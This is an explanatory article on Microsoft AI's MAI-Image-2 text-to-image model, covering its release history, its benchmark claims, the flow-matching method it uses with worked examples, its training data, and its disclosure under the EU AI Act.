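# Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 text-to-image model

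## What did Microsoft release in March 2026?

MAI-Image-2 is a text-to-image model, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that develops Microsoft's own AI models, announced it on 19 March 2026 and released it the same day on MAI Playground, a public website for trying the division's models. It succeeded MAI-Image-1, which came out five months earlier. Microsoft AI said the new model was better at realistic photographs, readable lettering and elaborate scenes, and that it placed the company among the top three developers on a public leaderboard. Microsoft AI has since released further versions, including MAI Image 2.7, which can also edit images.

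### Prompts, training and parameters

Text-to-image models date from the mid-2010s. In 2015, researchers at the University of Toronto built one that produced images of 32 by 32 pixels, roughly the size of a desktop icon. By 2022, the best systems produced images that approached the quality of photographs.

The user supplies a prompt, a written description of the image that can be a single word or a long paragraph. Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator*, a help page for the image tool in the company's search engine, compares the prompt "astronaut" with a longer one that specifies a close-up photo, a glowing suit made of plasma, a visor that hides the face, and bright colours. The short prompt leaves the pose, the setting, the light and the choice between photograph and drawing to the model. The longer prompt gives the user more control but also contains more instructions that the model can miss.

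The model learns what an astronaut looks like through training, in which it processes a very large number of examples, rather than from a programmer's description. In a report on generative AI summarised by HHR Art Law (2025), the US Copyright Office defines machine learning as the design of systems that improve from data "without relying on explicitly programmed rules", and calls the examples training data. MAI-Image-2's training data consisted of images paired with captions, short texts describing what each image shows, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), the developer's document on the model's design, uses and risks. Theَ examples covered everyday objects, natural scenes, people and abstract concepts. A model can learn which colours and textures go with the word "ice" from many pictures whose captions mention it. It can also combine things that never appeared together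 in training. For example, the Toronto model of 2015 could already produce a crude image of a stop sign flying through a blue sky.

Training adjusts numbers inside the model called parameters. *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, a note by the law firm Sidley on the same Copyright Office report, describes a model's weights as numerical parameters that determine how much the various features of the data count. These numbers produce nothing useful at first, and training changes them in small steps until the model's output fits the captions better. After training, they stay the same for every prompt. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size and of how much computing each image takes, but it doesn't determine how good the images are. Microsoft AI says MAI-Image-2 has between 10 and 50 billion parameters, not counting "embedding" parameters, which typically turn pieces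 of text into numbers that the model can process. Training ran from January to March 2026.

### From OpenAI's models to MAI-Image-1

By March 2026, Microsoft had offered image generation for more than three years, mostly with models from its partner OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It began in October 2022 with a limited preview of Image Creator in Bing, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Microsoft vice president Ben-Zur (2022) wrote in *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing fun* that, as precautions, Image Creator would not show text from the prompt in its pictures and might distort faces. By 2026, Microsoft was promoting readable text and accurate skin tones as selling points.

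Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator more widely on 21 March 2023, adding it to Bing's chat feature and the Edge browser. It was built on "an advanced version" of OpenAI's DALL-E, according to Microsoft's *Create images with your words* (2023). In May 2025 the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gained the image generator of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Thurrott (2025) reported, while Bing Image Creator still used the older DALL-E 3. Bing Image Creator added GPT-4o later that year, and Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator adds GPT-4o alongside DALL-E3 for even more free ways* advertised a choice between the two OpenAI models.

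Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025), dated 13 October, described MAI-Image-1 as the company's first image generation model "developed entirely in-house". LMArena, a site since renamed Arena, ranks AI models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous outputs. The day before the announcement, it listed MAI-Image-1 in ninth place with a preliminary score of 1096, according to TestingCatalog (2025). Neowin's *Microsoft unveils MAI-Image-1, its first in-house developed image generation model* (2025) noted that the developers ahead of Microsoft were ByteDance, OpenAI, Google and Tencent, and called the result solid for a first attempt.

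Microsoft AI's main claim for MAI-Image-1 was that it produced varied images. The company said it had taken care to avoid repetitive or "generically-stylized" pictures by selecting training data rigorously and testing the model on tasks close to real creative work, with feedback from creative professionals. It also said the model was good at photorealism, especially landscapes and lighting effects such as reflections, and combined speed and quality in a way that would let people try out ideas quickly. It compared the model with "many larger, slower models" but named none of them and gave no timings, so the leaderboard place was the only part of the announcement that an outsider could check.

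MAI-Image-1 reached users on 4 November 2025. Bing Image Creator offered it as a third option beside DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, and Copilot Audio Expressions, a text-to-speech tool, used it to illustrate the stories that users generated in Story Mode. Microsoft AI lists it as available wherever those services are, although Digital Watch's *MAI-Image-1 arrives in Bing and Copilot with EU launch on the way* reported at the time that users in the European Union would have to wait. According to Microsoft's help page, Bing handled all editing with GPT-4o, so anyone who uploaded a picture to edit could not choose MAI-Image-1.

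Microsoft still relied on OpenAI even though it had an in-house model. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) told business customers that it was bringing OpenAI's newest image model, GPT-Image-1.5, to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot for office work. At the time, MAI-Image-2 was about to begin training.

### The claims for MAI-Image-2

Microsoft AI's Superintelligence team, a research group under Mustafa Suleyman, announced the model in *Introducing MAI Image 2* and said it was beginning to reach Copilot and Bing Image Creator. Microsoft AI wrote that it had spoken with photographers, designers and "visual storytellers", who made clear where a better model would help most in everyday creative work. The Decoder's *Microsoft's superintelligence team ships MAI-Image-2, a text-to-image generator* described this as building the model alongside them. Microsoft AI headed the passage "Built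 with creatives", but it described only conversations and did not say whom it consulted or how many people there were.

The first improvement was photorealism, which Microsoft AI described as natural light, accurate skin tones and surroundings that look lived-in. The company said this would spare users some retouching after generating an image. One published example used a prompt for "a glacier wall towering like a cathedral interior", with light refracting through layers of deep blue ice, cold mist in the air and a tiny human figure at the base for scale. The resulting picture shows a person in red winter clothing standing in a vast blue ice cave, lit by sunlight from an opening above. For the scene to be photorealistic, light has to pass through the translucent ice as it would in reality and fall on the figure and the walls from the same direction. The model added the red clothing, which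 was not in the prompt and makes the small figure easy to find against the blue.

The same picture illustrates what Microsoft AI meant by "rich, detailed scene generation", a heading that covered surreal concepts, ornate compositions and "ambitious worlds". Such scenes are difficult because the model has to satisfy many requests at once. A model could render beautiful ice and still fail this prompt by leaving out the person, or by making the person too large, which would destroy the impression of a cathedral.

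The announcement's clearest example of readable text is a café poster. It shows three oranges with green leaves below the name "THE IAM MAI CAFÉ", along with opening hours, a menu with prices, an offer of bottomless mimosas and the date of the announcement, 19 March 2026. Lettering is a harsher test than fruit because one wrong character can spoil a price or a name. Microsoft AI recommended the model for posters, infographics, slides and diagrams, and a Microsoft page for developers said that the text stays reliable across a wide range of fonts, sizes and orientations. The announcement does not include the poster's prompt, so readers can see that the words are legible but cannot check whether they match what was requested.

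Legible text was also no longer new. Fortune (2025) observed that DALL-E and other earlier generators usually garbled it, but GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI released in March 2025, could already fill a picture of a whiteboard with long, accurate writing. Microsoft was catching up with a capability its own customers had been getting from OpenAI's model for most of a year.

The model card contains some evidence that MAI-Image-2 improved on its predecessor. Human raters chose between images from different models, judging how well each matched the intent of the prompt and how attractive it was. Microsoft AI converted their choices into Elo scores, chess-style ratings in which the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one model to the other.

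| Category | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 1186 ± 12 | 1069 ± 5 | 117 |
| Product, branding and commercial design | 1191 ± 11 | 1085 ± 5 | 106 |
| Portraits | 1201 ± 17 | 1095 ± 6 | 106 |
| Photorealistic and cinematic imagery | 1201 ± 12 | 1104 ± 5 | 97 |
| 3D imaging and modelling | 1184 ± 22 | 1096 ± 8 | 88 |
| Art | 1191 ± 18 | 1104 ± 7 | 87 |
| Cartoon, anime and fantasy | 1186 ± 14 | 1100 ± 5 | 86 |
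| Overall | 1190 ± 8 | 1093 ± 4 | 97 |

On the usual Elo scale, the overall gap of 97 points means that raters would prefer the newer model in about 64 of 100 comparisons, a clear improvement. Text rendering, MAI-Image-1's weakest category, gained the most, which fits the announcement's emphasis, but the margins of error are too wide to rank its gain firmly above those for portraits or product design. Detailed scenes have no category of their own, and fantasy, perhaps the closest one, gained the least.

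Microsoft AI wrote that the model generally matched or beat comparable models, but it published no competitor's score and did not identify the raters. MAI-Image-1's overall score of 1093 in the table is so close to the 1096 on LMArena that the table's figures may come from LMArena votes. If so, they do not independently confirm the leaderboard result.

Microsoft AI said that it was "pushing MAI into the top three text-to-image labs in the world" on Arena, and that MAI-Image-2 ranked as "the #3 model family". Suleyman likewise wrote "#3 family" in a post that Neowin's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 cracks the top 3, challenging Google and OpenAI* (2026) reproduced. Both rankings are of developers or groups of related models, not single models. Much of the press dropped this distinction. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026) reported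 that the model itself had entered at number three, and The Decoder described a jump from ninth place to third. That overstates the climb, because ninth was MAI-Image-1's rank among individual models. If only the four companies that Neowin listed in October were ahead of Microsoft then, it rose from fifth to third among developers.

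## How does the model turn a written description into an image?

MAI-Image-2 is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a series of steps. The prompt influences every step. In the model card, Microsoft AI says that the model has a "diffusion-based generative architecture" and was trained with a "flow-matching loss". Training reduces this loss, which measures the error in the model's prediction of the direction that carries noise towards an image.

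The card also lists a maximum prompt length of 32K tokens, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. That is roughly 700 times the length of the average caption, about 45 tokens, in a set of 100 million captioned images used for the experiments in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The card lists a maximum image size of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Microsoft's developer documentation sets the limit as a total of 1,048,576 pixels, with at least 768 on each side, so a tall image of 768 by 1365 is also possible.

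The Decoder reported at launch that Microsoft hadn't shared technical details, and the announcement had nothing on architecture. The card contains some details and is dated 18 March 2026, the day before the release, but it may not have been online when The Decoder published its article. Microsoft's pages are also inconsistent. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), the model's entry in the company's catalogue for developers, still had "The provider has not supplied this information" under architecture and training time after an update in May. The same entry gives the maximum prompt length as 131,072 tokens, about four times the figure in the card.

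Microsoft AI describes the method in only a few sentences, but researchers have published the full mathematics of flow matching.

### Learning the direction from noise to image

Two groups published closely related versions of the method in the autumn of 2022. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) called theirs rectified flow in *Flow Straight and Fast*. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced the name Microsoft AI uses, flow matching, in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*.

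To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers. A full-size image from MAI-Image-2 has three colour values for each of its 1,048,576 pixels, or about 3.1 million numbers. Let x_1 stand for an image from the training data, and x_0 for a list of the same length that contains only random numbers, which is the noise. A straight path connects the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

Here t is a time that runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the formula gives pure noise, at t = 1 it gives the image, and at t = 0.5 it gives an equal blend of both. To find how fast the blend changes, take the derivative with respect to t. The first term contributes −x_0 and the second contributes x_1, so

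dx_t/dt = x_1 − x_0

This is the velocity, the direction and speed at which each number in the list changes. It stays the same along the whole path because t no longer appears in the formula.

A single training example works as follows. The training program takes an image and its caption c, generates some noise, picks a random time t and blends the image with the noise. The network, which is the part of the model that holds most of the parameters, receives the blend, the time and the caption, and predicts a velocity v. The loss compares that prediction with the true velocity:

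L = average of ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (x_1 − x_0)‖²

The double bars and the square mean that the program squares the difference for each number in the list and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over many images, noises and times. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the formulas with noise at t = 0. *NanoFLUX* (2026), a paper on shrinking image models to fit on phones, uses the same loss with the prompt as an input, but reverses the direction of time, with noise at t = 1.

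The network receives x_0 and x_1 already blended into a noisy picture, and it must predict from that picture and a caption which way the clean image lies. The training program made the blend, so it always has the correct answer and can compute the loss without generating a whole picture first. Lipman and colleagues presented this as a main advantage over earlier training methods for models of this kind, which had to simulate the entire path from noise to data repeatedly.

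When a user asks for a picture, there is no x_1 to aim at. The program starts with fresh noise, obtains a velocity from the network, moves the picture a short distance in that direction and repeats. With steps of length h, the rule is

x_(t+h) = x_t + h·v(x_t, t, c)

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity. *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of random processes, uses it for its flow-matching model, running the network once per step.

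For example, suppose a pixel has a value of −0.6 in the noise and 0.8 in the image, on a scale where −1 is black and 1 is white. The velocity is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. With four equal steps of length 0.25, each step adds 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, so the pixel moves from −0.6 through −0.25, 0.10 and 0.45 to 0.8. Since the velocity never changes, a single step of length 1 would give the same result.

### Why the real paths curve

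Real generation is harder because many images fit any prompt. Suppose that two images in the training data have the same caption and appear equally often, and that the pixel is a bright 0.8 in one and a dark −0.8 in the other. Starting from noise of −0.6, the correct velocity is 1.4 for the bright image and −0.2 for the dark one, but the network can predict only one velocity. If it predicts 1.4, the squared error is 0 half the time and 2.56 the other half, which averages 1.28. If it predicts 0.6, the average of the two velocities, the squared error is 0.64 every time. Training to reduce the squared error therefore pushes the network towards predicting the average.

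According to Liu and colleagues, the best possible velocity at any point is the average of the directions of all the straight lines through that point at that time. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) defines the target of flow matching in the same way. In a text-to-image model, the average covers all images compatible with both the prompt and the current noisy picture, with more weight on the more probable ones.

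The table compares the two cases, assuming a network that has learned the averages perfectly and noise that follows a standard bell curve.

| Time | One possible image: pixel value | Velocity | Two possible images: pixel value | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 1.40 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.40 | −0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.40 | −0.34 | −0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.40 | −0.37 | −1.71 |
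| 1 | 0.80 | | −0.80 | |

With two possible images, the pixel first gets brighter, then turns back and ends up dark. At the start, its value contains no information about which image it belongs to, so both count equally. By t = 0.25, a value of −0.45 fits the dark image somewhat better, with a probability of 58%. That probability rises to 75% at t = 0.5 and above 99.9% at t = 0.75, so the velocity then points almost exactly at the dark image.

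This is also why the model needs several steps. One large step from the start would take the pixel to −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, a mid-grey that occurs in neither image. Doing this for every pixel would produce a blur of all the images that fit the prompt. With smaller steps, the network can correct the direction as the picture becomes more definite.

Liu and colleagues proved that if the network learns the average velocities exactly and the program follows them exactly, the generated images occur with the same frequencies as the training images. In the example, the half of the noise values above zero end at the bright image and the half below zero end at the dark one, rather than at an average of the two. The straight lines used in training often cross, but the paths followed during generation can't, because the network gives only one direction for each point and time. Liu and colleagues describe the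 paths as "rewired" at the crossings.

Older diffusion models also moved from noise to an image, but they usually learned to predict the noise in a picture. Wu and colleagues explain that these models could need hundreds of runs of the network to make one image. Lipman and colleagues showed that these models' paths are a special case of flow matching, so Microsoft AI's two terms are compatible. "Diffusion" refers to the gradual removal of noise, and "flow matching" to the way the network learned to do it. Lipman and colleagues also found that the older paths could overshoot the final image and turn back, whereas each straight training path leads directly to its image. Training on straight paths tends to make the paths in generation straighter, so fewer steps are enough, but it doesn't guarantee that they are straight, as the table shows.

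The number of steps used to make a picture varies widely. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a competing model from the Chinese developer Qwen, compares pictures made in 40 steps with pictures from a version that runs the network only four times. Qwen made the faster version by distillation, in which a second model learns to match the first one's results in fewer steps. It describes the pictures as visually comparable, but supports this only with selected examples, not measurements. Microsoft has not disclosed how many steps MAI-Image-2 takes. Its documentation lists only the prompt, width and height as settings for a picture, so developers using the model can't change the number of steps to see what difference it makes.

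### How the prompt steers each step

The network needs numbers as input, so a text encoder turns each token of the caption c into a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. In the most common design, according to Chandrasegaran and colleagues, a language model is trained separately on large amounts of text, and its output then steers an image generator. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, uses Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images.

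Microsoft has not named the text encoder in MAI-Image-2. The model card lists "N/A" under model dependencies, which could mean that the system contains no outside model, or that Microsoft AI didn't count a text encoder as a dependency. The long prompt limit is weak evidence that the encoder is a large language model.

A pretrained language model isn't strictly necessary either. Chandrasegaran and colleagues built a family of image models called Halcyon, which learned language only from the captions of their 100 million images. They compared these with models that had pretrained text encoders, scoring each on how far the statistics of its images differed from those of real ones (lower is better). A Halcyon model with 0.52 billion parameters scored 48.0, against 63.3 for a version of the older LlamaGen model, and took about one-eighteenth as much total computing to train. The experiments used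 small images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the largest Halcyon model had 4 billion parameters, so they don't establish what works best at MAI-Image-2's size, but they are a reason not to assume that Microsoft followed the usual design.

Wu and colleagues describe three ways of feeding the encoded prompt into the network:

- The prompt can set scaling factors that strengthen or weaken values inside the network.
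- In cross-attention, the network calculates how much weight each region of the picture should give to each token. With the glacier prompt from Microsoft AI's announcement, the region at the foot of the ice could draw mostly on "tiny human figure" and the wall above it on "deep blue ice".
- The network can process text tokens and pieces of the image together in one sequence, so that information passes in both directions. Wu and colleagues credit an influential version of this design with much better comprehension of prompts and better lettering, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses it.

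Any of these would fit Microsoft AI's description of MAI-Image-2.

Many systems strengthen the prompt's influence further with classifier-free guidance. During training, the program leaves out the caption for a fraction of the images, 10% in both Halcyon and Qwen-Image-2.0, so the network also learns to generate without a prompt. During generation, the program obtains one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference. For a flow-matching model the formula is

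v = v_without + γ·(v_with − v_without)

where γ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose that the pixel at −0.6 has a velocity of 0.6 without a prompt, because the image could be bright or dark, and that a prompt for a bright image raises it to 1.4. With γ = 1, the formula simply gives 1.4. With γ = 2, it gives 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, a much stronger push towards the bright image. The price is a second prediction at each step and, if γ is too high, pictures that look exaggerated or too much alike. Microsoft has not disclosed whether MAI-Image-2 uses this method or another one.

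Some systems also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image network. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a separate language model that expands short requests into detailed descriptions, adding information on light, materials and layout. Its developers trained this model to restore details they had removed from long descriptions. Microsoft has not disclosed whether its products similarly rewrite prompts for MAI-Image-2. If they do, details such as the red clothing in the glacier picture could have come from the rewritten prompt.

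### Working on compressed images

Processing 3.1 million numbers at every step takes a lot of computation, so most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture. An image encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller grid, the model carries out the steps from noise to image on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The formulas stay the same, except that x_0 and x_1 stand for compressed lists.

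Wu and colleagues describe shrinking each side of the image by a factor of eight as the classic choice, which leaves one grid position for every 64 pixels. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side by a factor of 16, so a 1024 by 1024 pixel image has 4,096 positions instead of 16,384. Each position holds 64 numbers, compared with 16 in a common eightfold design, so both produce 262,144 numbers in total, a twelfth as many as in the original image. Having fewer positions reduces computation because the network has to relate each position to all the others.

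Microsoft has not disclosed whether MAI-Image-2 compresses images. Compression is likely for a commercial model, but some researchers have built generators that work directly on pixels, which avoids the errors that compression introduces.

### Why legible lettering is hard

Those errors matter most for small text. On a page 1024 pixels high with 40 lines of writing, each line is about 26 pixels high, including the space around it, and less than two grid positions high after sixteenfold compression. The numbers at those positions have to preserve the difference between an "e" and a "c".

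The Qwen-Image-2.0 paper measured this loss by compressing pictures and restoring them, with no generation in between. It scored the restored pictures in decibels, where higher is better. On images full of text, the compressor from a video model called Wan2.1 scored 26.77. The earlier Qwen-Image used the same compressor, but with a decoder trained further on text-rich material, and scored 36.63. That gain of nearly 10 decibels cut the squared error to about one-tenth. On ordinary images the gain was only about 2 decibels. The text images came from Qwen's own collection, which may favour its models, but the comparison suggests that developers can repair much of the damage to letters without compressing the picture any less.

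Spelling is a separate problem. Text encoders usually receive tokens, which covered almost five characters on average in the experiments of Chandrasegaran and colleagues. The network may therefore get a numerical code for "menu" that doesn't explicitly list its letters, and has to learn from pictures which shapes belong to that code and in what order. *TextPixs* (2025), which proposes a system for better lettering, attributes poor results to this lack of spelling knowledge, confusion about where each character goes, and the absence of direct feedback about whether the text is right.

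The flow-matching loss gives the network little feedback on small letters. A letter 20 pixels wide and 30 high covers 600 pixels, or about 0.06% of a full-size image. If the network gets it wrong, the total squared error hardly changes, although a reader notices at once. When two letters are both plausible, the network predicts the average of their strokes, which is a grey smear, and the remaining steps may not be enough to turn it into either letter.

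Training on many examples helps a model draw text correctly. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) tested how accurately models draw Chinese characters in three groups, from the most common to the rarest. Qwen-Image got 97.29% of the common characters right, 40.53% of the middle group and 6.48% of the rarest. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 got 68.37%, 15.97% and 3.55%. Both models did far better on the characters that probably appeared most often in their training data, though rare characters may also be harder to draw. Microsoft added computer-made pictures of billboards and other lettering to MAI-Image-2's training data to improve spelling, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026).

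Longer text is also harder to render. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026), older models such as SDXL often produced unrecognisable characters or fragments when asked to reproduce 64 words, and they failed almost completely on longer passages. The stronger models in the study generally produced clear text, but the Qwen-Image-2.0 report lists distorted characters, missing characters and collapsing layouts as problems that grow with the length of the text. Microsoft AI's café poster is therefore an easier test than a dense infographic or slide.

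### Size and computing power

Microsoft AI gives the model's size as a range of 10 to 50 billion parameters, which leaves the cost of running it uncertain. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model would take up 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory. The card also doesn't specify whether the range includes the text encoder, or whether the model uses all its parameters for every picture. HunyuanImage 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 80 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time, according to Wu and colleagues.

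Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 2 June, gives 20 billion parameters for a later model, again without embeddings. MAI-Image-2 could be the same size, since 20 billion falls within its range and a company might naturally keep the same size from one version to the next. But the size could also have changed, because training of the later model began on 17 April, after MAI-Image-2 was finished, and Microsoft described it as "rebuilt from the ground up" for editing images. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) also gives 20 billion, but it lists the same starting date for training, so versions 2.5 and 2.6 probably share much of their training. If they do, the second card adds little evidence about MAI-Image-2. The card for MAI-Image-2e, a faster variant of MAI-Image-2, repeats the range of 10 to 50 billion.

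Microsoft AI has disclosed even less about the training process. Qwen's developers reported 700,000 training steps at low resolution, 250,000 at rising resolutions and about 10,000 on carefully selected images. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and is trained to produce more like those that score well on qualities such as attractiveness and agreement with the prompt. This last stage can change a model's style considerably, because flow matching by itself only teaches a model to imitate its training images. Microsoft AI has not disclosed whether it used a comparable stage for MAI-Image-2. In the model card, it mentions human preferences only as a way of evaluating the model.

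Microsoft has not disclosed the computing power used for training either. The Next Web noted that the launch announcement mentioned a working cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips but didn't give its size and seemed to be referring to future models. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* later compared the speeds of MAI-Image-2 and its faster variant on Nvidia's H100 chips, but those tests measured image generation rather than training. The training dates don't help much, because a run between January and March could have used hundreds of chips or many thousands.

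## What was the model trained on, and how much did Microsoft disclose?

Microsoft trained MAI-Image-2 on more than a billion images from the public web, Wikipedia, private deals and 3D software. AI models wrote many of the captions. Microsoft disclosed this in a public data summary dated 19 March 2026, the day it released the model. The summary follows a form that the European Commission requires from developers of general-purpose AI models. Microsoft answered most of the questions on the form, but the only image source it named was Wikipedia.

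### Where the images came from

The form offers three ranges for the number of images: fewer than 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and more than 1 billion. Microsoft ticked the largest, so the collection could contain 1.1 billion images or 10 billion. For text, it ticked 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. A billion captions of 45 tokens each, the average in the image set that Chandrasegaran and colleagues used, would come to 45 billion tokens, well inside that range. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for the form, chose "broad, approximate ranges" over the precise figures that campaigners had proposed.

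Microsoft did not break the total down by source. The web was probably the largest source, since few others hold a billion pictures. Bingbot, the program that visits web pages for Microsoft's search engine, collected images from February 2024 to January 2026. It also collected their alt text, a short description that a page's author can add for people who can't see the picture. Microsoft says it then filtered the images for duplicates, watermarks, quality and attractiveness. It left out pages behind paywalls, sites that had opted out of training, and every domain on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for counterfeiting and piracy.

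Microsoft licensed other images from rights holders and obtained more from third parties, a category on the form that includes database providers and data intermediaries. It named none of these companies because the deals "are bound by confidentiality terms and conditions", and promised to update the summary if the parties agreed to publicise a partnership.

The web images matter because Microsoft had said that it trained its MAI models only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". In June 2026, The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reported that a technical paper from the company contradicted this. The programmer Simon Willison had noticed that the paper listed Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources. The paper concerns a text model, so it is not evidence about MAI-Image-2. But Microsoft's summary for the image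 model had listed crawled web pages three months earlier, so licensed pictures were only part of that model's data too.

Microsoft says it used no prompts and no data from its other products to train MAI-Image-2. Its general policy is looser. *Data for AI model development* lists data from consumer services among the categories Microsoft trains on, and says that data from Copilot, Bing and its news service MSN helps train Copilot's models unless users opt out.

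Microsoft says it paid special attention to pictures with complex lighting, such as shadows, and to portraits and full-body shots. These choices match the natural light and accurate skin tones that Microsoft AI advertised. The newest datasets date from February 2026, after the crawl had ended and training had begun, so Microsoft probably added some licensed or machine-made material during training.

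### Machine-written captions and 3D billboards

Alt text often makes a poor caption because it may be only a product code, or missing altogether, which leaves the model with no useful words to connect with the picture. Microsoft says it made extensive use of vision language models, which generate descriptions of images, to write new captions. It says it wanted to improve "alignment", meaning the match between a picture and its text, and to avoid sensitive content.

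The captioning models affect what the image model can learn. If they regularly miscount objects or leave out the direction of the light, MAI-Image-2 will have trouble following prompts about those things. On the form, developers are supposed to name any models they used that are on the market. Microsoft named one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which captioned about 1,000 images, less than one in a million of the total. It described the rest only as licensed or open source, so outsiders can't tell which models wrote most of the machine-made captions.

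Microsoft says all the text was in English. Yet the prominent web addresses in the crawl included the country codes of Japan, Germany, Russia, China, Brazil and five other countries. Much of the alt text on those sites would have been in other languages. Microsoft may have discarded that text or replaced it with English captions, but it didn't explain what it did.

Microsoft used "an open-source 3D creation suite" to make the billboard pictures it added to improve the model's spelling. In such software, a person builds a scene from virtual objects, puts lettering on a surface, and places lights and a camera. The program then calculates what the camera would see, including how the letters shrink with distance and where shadows fall across them.

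This has an advantage over photographs because whoever builds the billboard also types its text, so the caption can give the exact spelling. A captioning model has to read the words in a photograph of a real billboard and may misread them. A designer can also show the same words in different fonts, from the side or at dusk, which gives the image model varied examples of the same text. Because a billboard's letters can fill much of the picture, mistakes in them can add more to the flow-matching loss than mistakes in small print.

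Microsoft said synthetic data helped improve text in images, but it did not disclose how many rendered pictures it used or publish a comparison with a model trained without them. The billboards may have contributed to MAI-Image-2's large gain in text rendering, but so may the new captions or changes to the model itself.

### What EU law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the requirement is meant to make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

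The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* sets out. Models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. MAI-Image-2 is too new to qualify for that delay, but Microsoft wrote "Coming soon" in the form's field for the date the model reached the EU market. If the model was not yet available there, Microsoft published the summary before it was legally required to.

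The Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit would apply to Microsoft, because it exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

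The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with its copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Microsoft had published a form for MAI-Image-2, so it is unlikely to have received a request over a missing form for this model. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then be fined for not replying.

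Enforcement was still at an early stage in December 2026. On 2 December, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had been "very cooperative" before August but now expected developers to have their documents ready. Neither he nor Euractiv reported any fines.

### How outside researchers graded the summary

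The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has graded Microsoft's summary along with dozens of others. Blankvoort and Pandit of the lab and Gahntz of Mozilla developed the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026).

*Methodology* (2026) sets out separate scores for a summary's transparency and usefulness. For transparency, assessors check whether each part of the form is clear, complete, consistent and correct. A useful summary lets people understand the training and take action where necessary, and assessors check whether people affected by the training can access and understand the information. A photographer, for example, might want to know whether Microsoft used a website that hosts her pictures, and whom to contact if it did.

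The lab's assessment of MAI-Image-2, dated 21 July 2026, gave the summary 70.12% for transparency, a C+, and 46.2% for usefulness, a D+.

| Part of the summary | Transparency (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 85.19 | 81.58 |
| General information | 71.33 | 78.57 |
| Public data sources | 29.84 | 44.44 |
| Private data sources | 89.12 | 100.00 |
| Crawled data | 80.03 | 39.76 |
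| User data | 100.00 | Not scored |
| Synthetic and other data | 65.22 | Not scored |
| Data processing | 75.00 | 26.09 |
| Overall | 70.12 | 46.20 |

The lab credited Microsoft with mostly following the official form's structure and adding some "generally helpful" fields. It objected mainly that Microsoft answered some key questions in general terms where the form encourages detail. Public data sources scored lowest for transparency, and data processing scored lowest for usefulness.

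Microsoft's answers on public data sources support the criticism. Microsoft referred to "publicly available datasets" but named only Wikipedia, without a date or version. It described the others as filtered for safety and quality, "with an emphasis on people, scenes, and objects". That description would fit almost any collection of photographs, so a rights holder can't use it to find out whether a particular dataset was used.

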